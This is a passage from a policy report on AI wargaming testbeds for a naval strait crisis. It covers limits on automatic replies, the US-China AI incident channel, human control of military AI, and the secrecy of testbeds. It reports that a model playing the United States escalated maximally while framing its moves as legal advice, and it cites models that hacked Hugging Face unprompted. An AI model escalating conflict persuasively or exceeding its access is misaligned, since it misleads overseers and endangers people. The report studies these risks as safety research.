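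| Incident channel | How often a message changes a decision before the next threshold | Both sides in the simulation believe every message |

Switching domains could cancel the entire benefit of a limit. In the matrix example, cyber and electronic replies replaced the blocked kinetic ones, and the exchange became unstable again.

Human approval can fail even when the AI adviser tells the truth. In one of Adl and Williams's games, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and reached the maximum escalation score with few detected lies. It justified its moves in legal and institutional language, and a tired duty officer might well trust a recommendation that reads like legal advice. This single case shows that software that checks an adviser only for deception could miss a recommendation to escalate.

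Jensen and colleagues note that differences within and between models make safeguards and limits on deployment hard to design. A minister should therefore see how each safeguard or limit performed with each model. If a limit works only with one company's model, the navy may need to specify that model in the rule.

### What the United States and China agreed

An incident channel is the only measure in the table that Blue can't adopt alone. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American statement and "in" November in the Chinese one. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis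 communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. But the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to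 keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The effect of the rule depends heavily on how "major" is defined. In the strait, the disabled server and the two lost drones might not count as major, and the rule would then allow every automatic act up to 02:13. A testbed could help negotiators test definitions. Researchers could define a major action as one that kills somebody, then as one that destroys equipment, then as any act against a system on the other side's territory. For each definition, they would count how many games cross one of Red's or Blue's thresholds before the rule applies.

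The wording that ChinaTechNews.com quotes doesn't define "incident" either. Red's captain regards the jamming as routine and would see nothing to report, while Blue's software treats it as a sign of attack. A channel could clear up this misunderstanding if someone thought to use it.

If machines reply every two seconds and a message between the two naval staffs takes ten minutes, it arrives after about 300 replies. A channel that slow might help both governments calm down afterwards, but it couldn't stop the first exchange on its own. It might if both sides also delayed their automatic replies by more than ten minutes. Researchers should therefore test the delay and the channel separately and together, and include games in which Red lies or Blue doesn't believe a true message.

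### Sharing a testbed with allies and rivals

Allies who might have to act together can learn from joint games. The attachés in NSI's Arctic game disagreed about how hard to press Russia, and a testbed in which one player represents a whole alliance would not show such disagreements. Allied researchers can also repeat each other's experiments on their own simulators, which might reveal an error in the original simulator that affects every game run on it.

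Sharing with a rival could help with the testbed's hardest problem, which is modeling how Red's machines behave, because Red already understands them. Neither navy would hand over its software, but each could give a third party a sealed program that takes in radar and network reports and returns moves. The third party would run the two programs against each other and tell both governments only whether the exchange escalated.

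Both sides would have reasons to cheat. Red could submit a less aggressive program than the one on its ships, and nobody could tell from the games. It could also use the games to spy on Blue. If Red knows only that Blue's air defence opens fire at some distance between 10 and 25 kilometres, it can find that distance to within a kilometre in four well-chosen games, provided it can see whether Blue fires.

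Sharing only the scenario would be safer. Each government could run it privately and then tell the other which acts it saw as crossing a threshold. Either side could lie about this too, but an honest comparison might reveal that jamming one side considers routine looks to the other like a sign of attack. The US-China dialogue seems a natural place to try this, since its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks.

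### Secrecy, leaks and more aggressive agents

Red has reason to steal a testbed that contains Blue's real rules, because its logs record which combinations of events make Blue's software overreact. Red could use them as a list of provocations. AI players may add to the risk of a leak. Cohen doubts that a language model would reliably keep a game's secrets, and cites an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being directed to. An AI player with Blue's firing rules in its prompt should have no connection to the internet.

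League and Dawson want researchers to have access to classified information, and they see models stored on local machines as one way to keep it secure. But the most advanced models may not be available for local use, and decision-makers may be consulting those models.

Too much secrecy also shields mistakes from scrutiny, as the long-hidden report on Millennium Challenge shows. Researchers could publish the design, the controls, the failures and a version of the prompts that uses invented countries. They could keep the real firing ranges and alert rules classified and let independent reviewers with security clearance inspect them.

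The search for escalation paths creates a different hazard, because researchers may train a red agent by rewarding it whenever the crisis gets out of control. If the training works, the agent will be good at provoking Blue, and anyone who wanted a conflict in the strait could use a stolen copy to plan one. Researchers should protect the agent as carefully as Blue's real rules and delete it once they no longer need it to test fixes.

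Published game logs could also affect later models. Panda and Reddie ask nuclear strategists to write more about restraint and about tolerating defeat, because future models will learn from what they write. By the same reasoning, thousands of public transcripts in which AI players argue for nuclear strikes might make later models slightly more likely to do the same. It is unclear whether they would have any effect among all the other text a model learns from. Researchers can reduce the risk with little effort by giving the full logs only to other research teams that ask for them.
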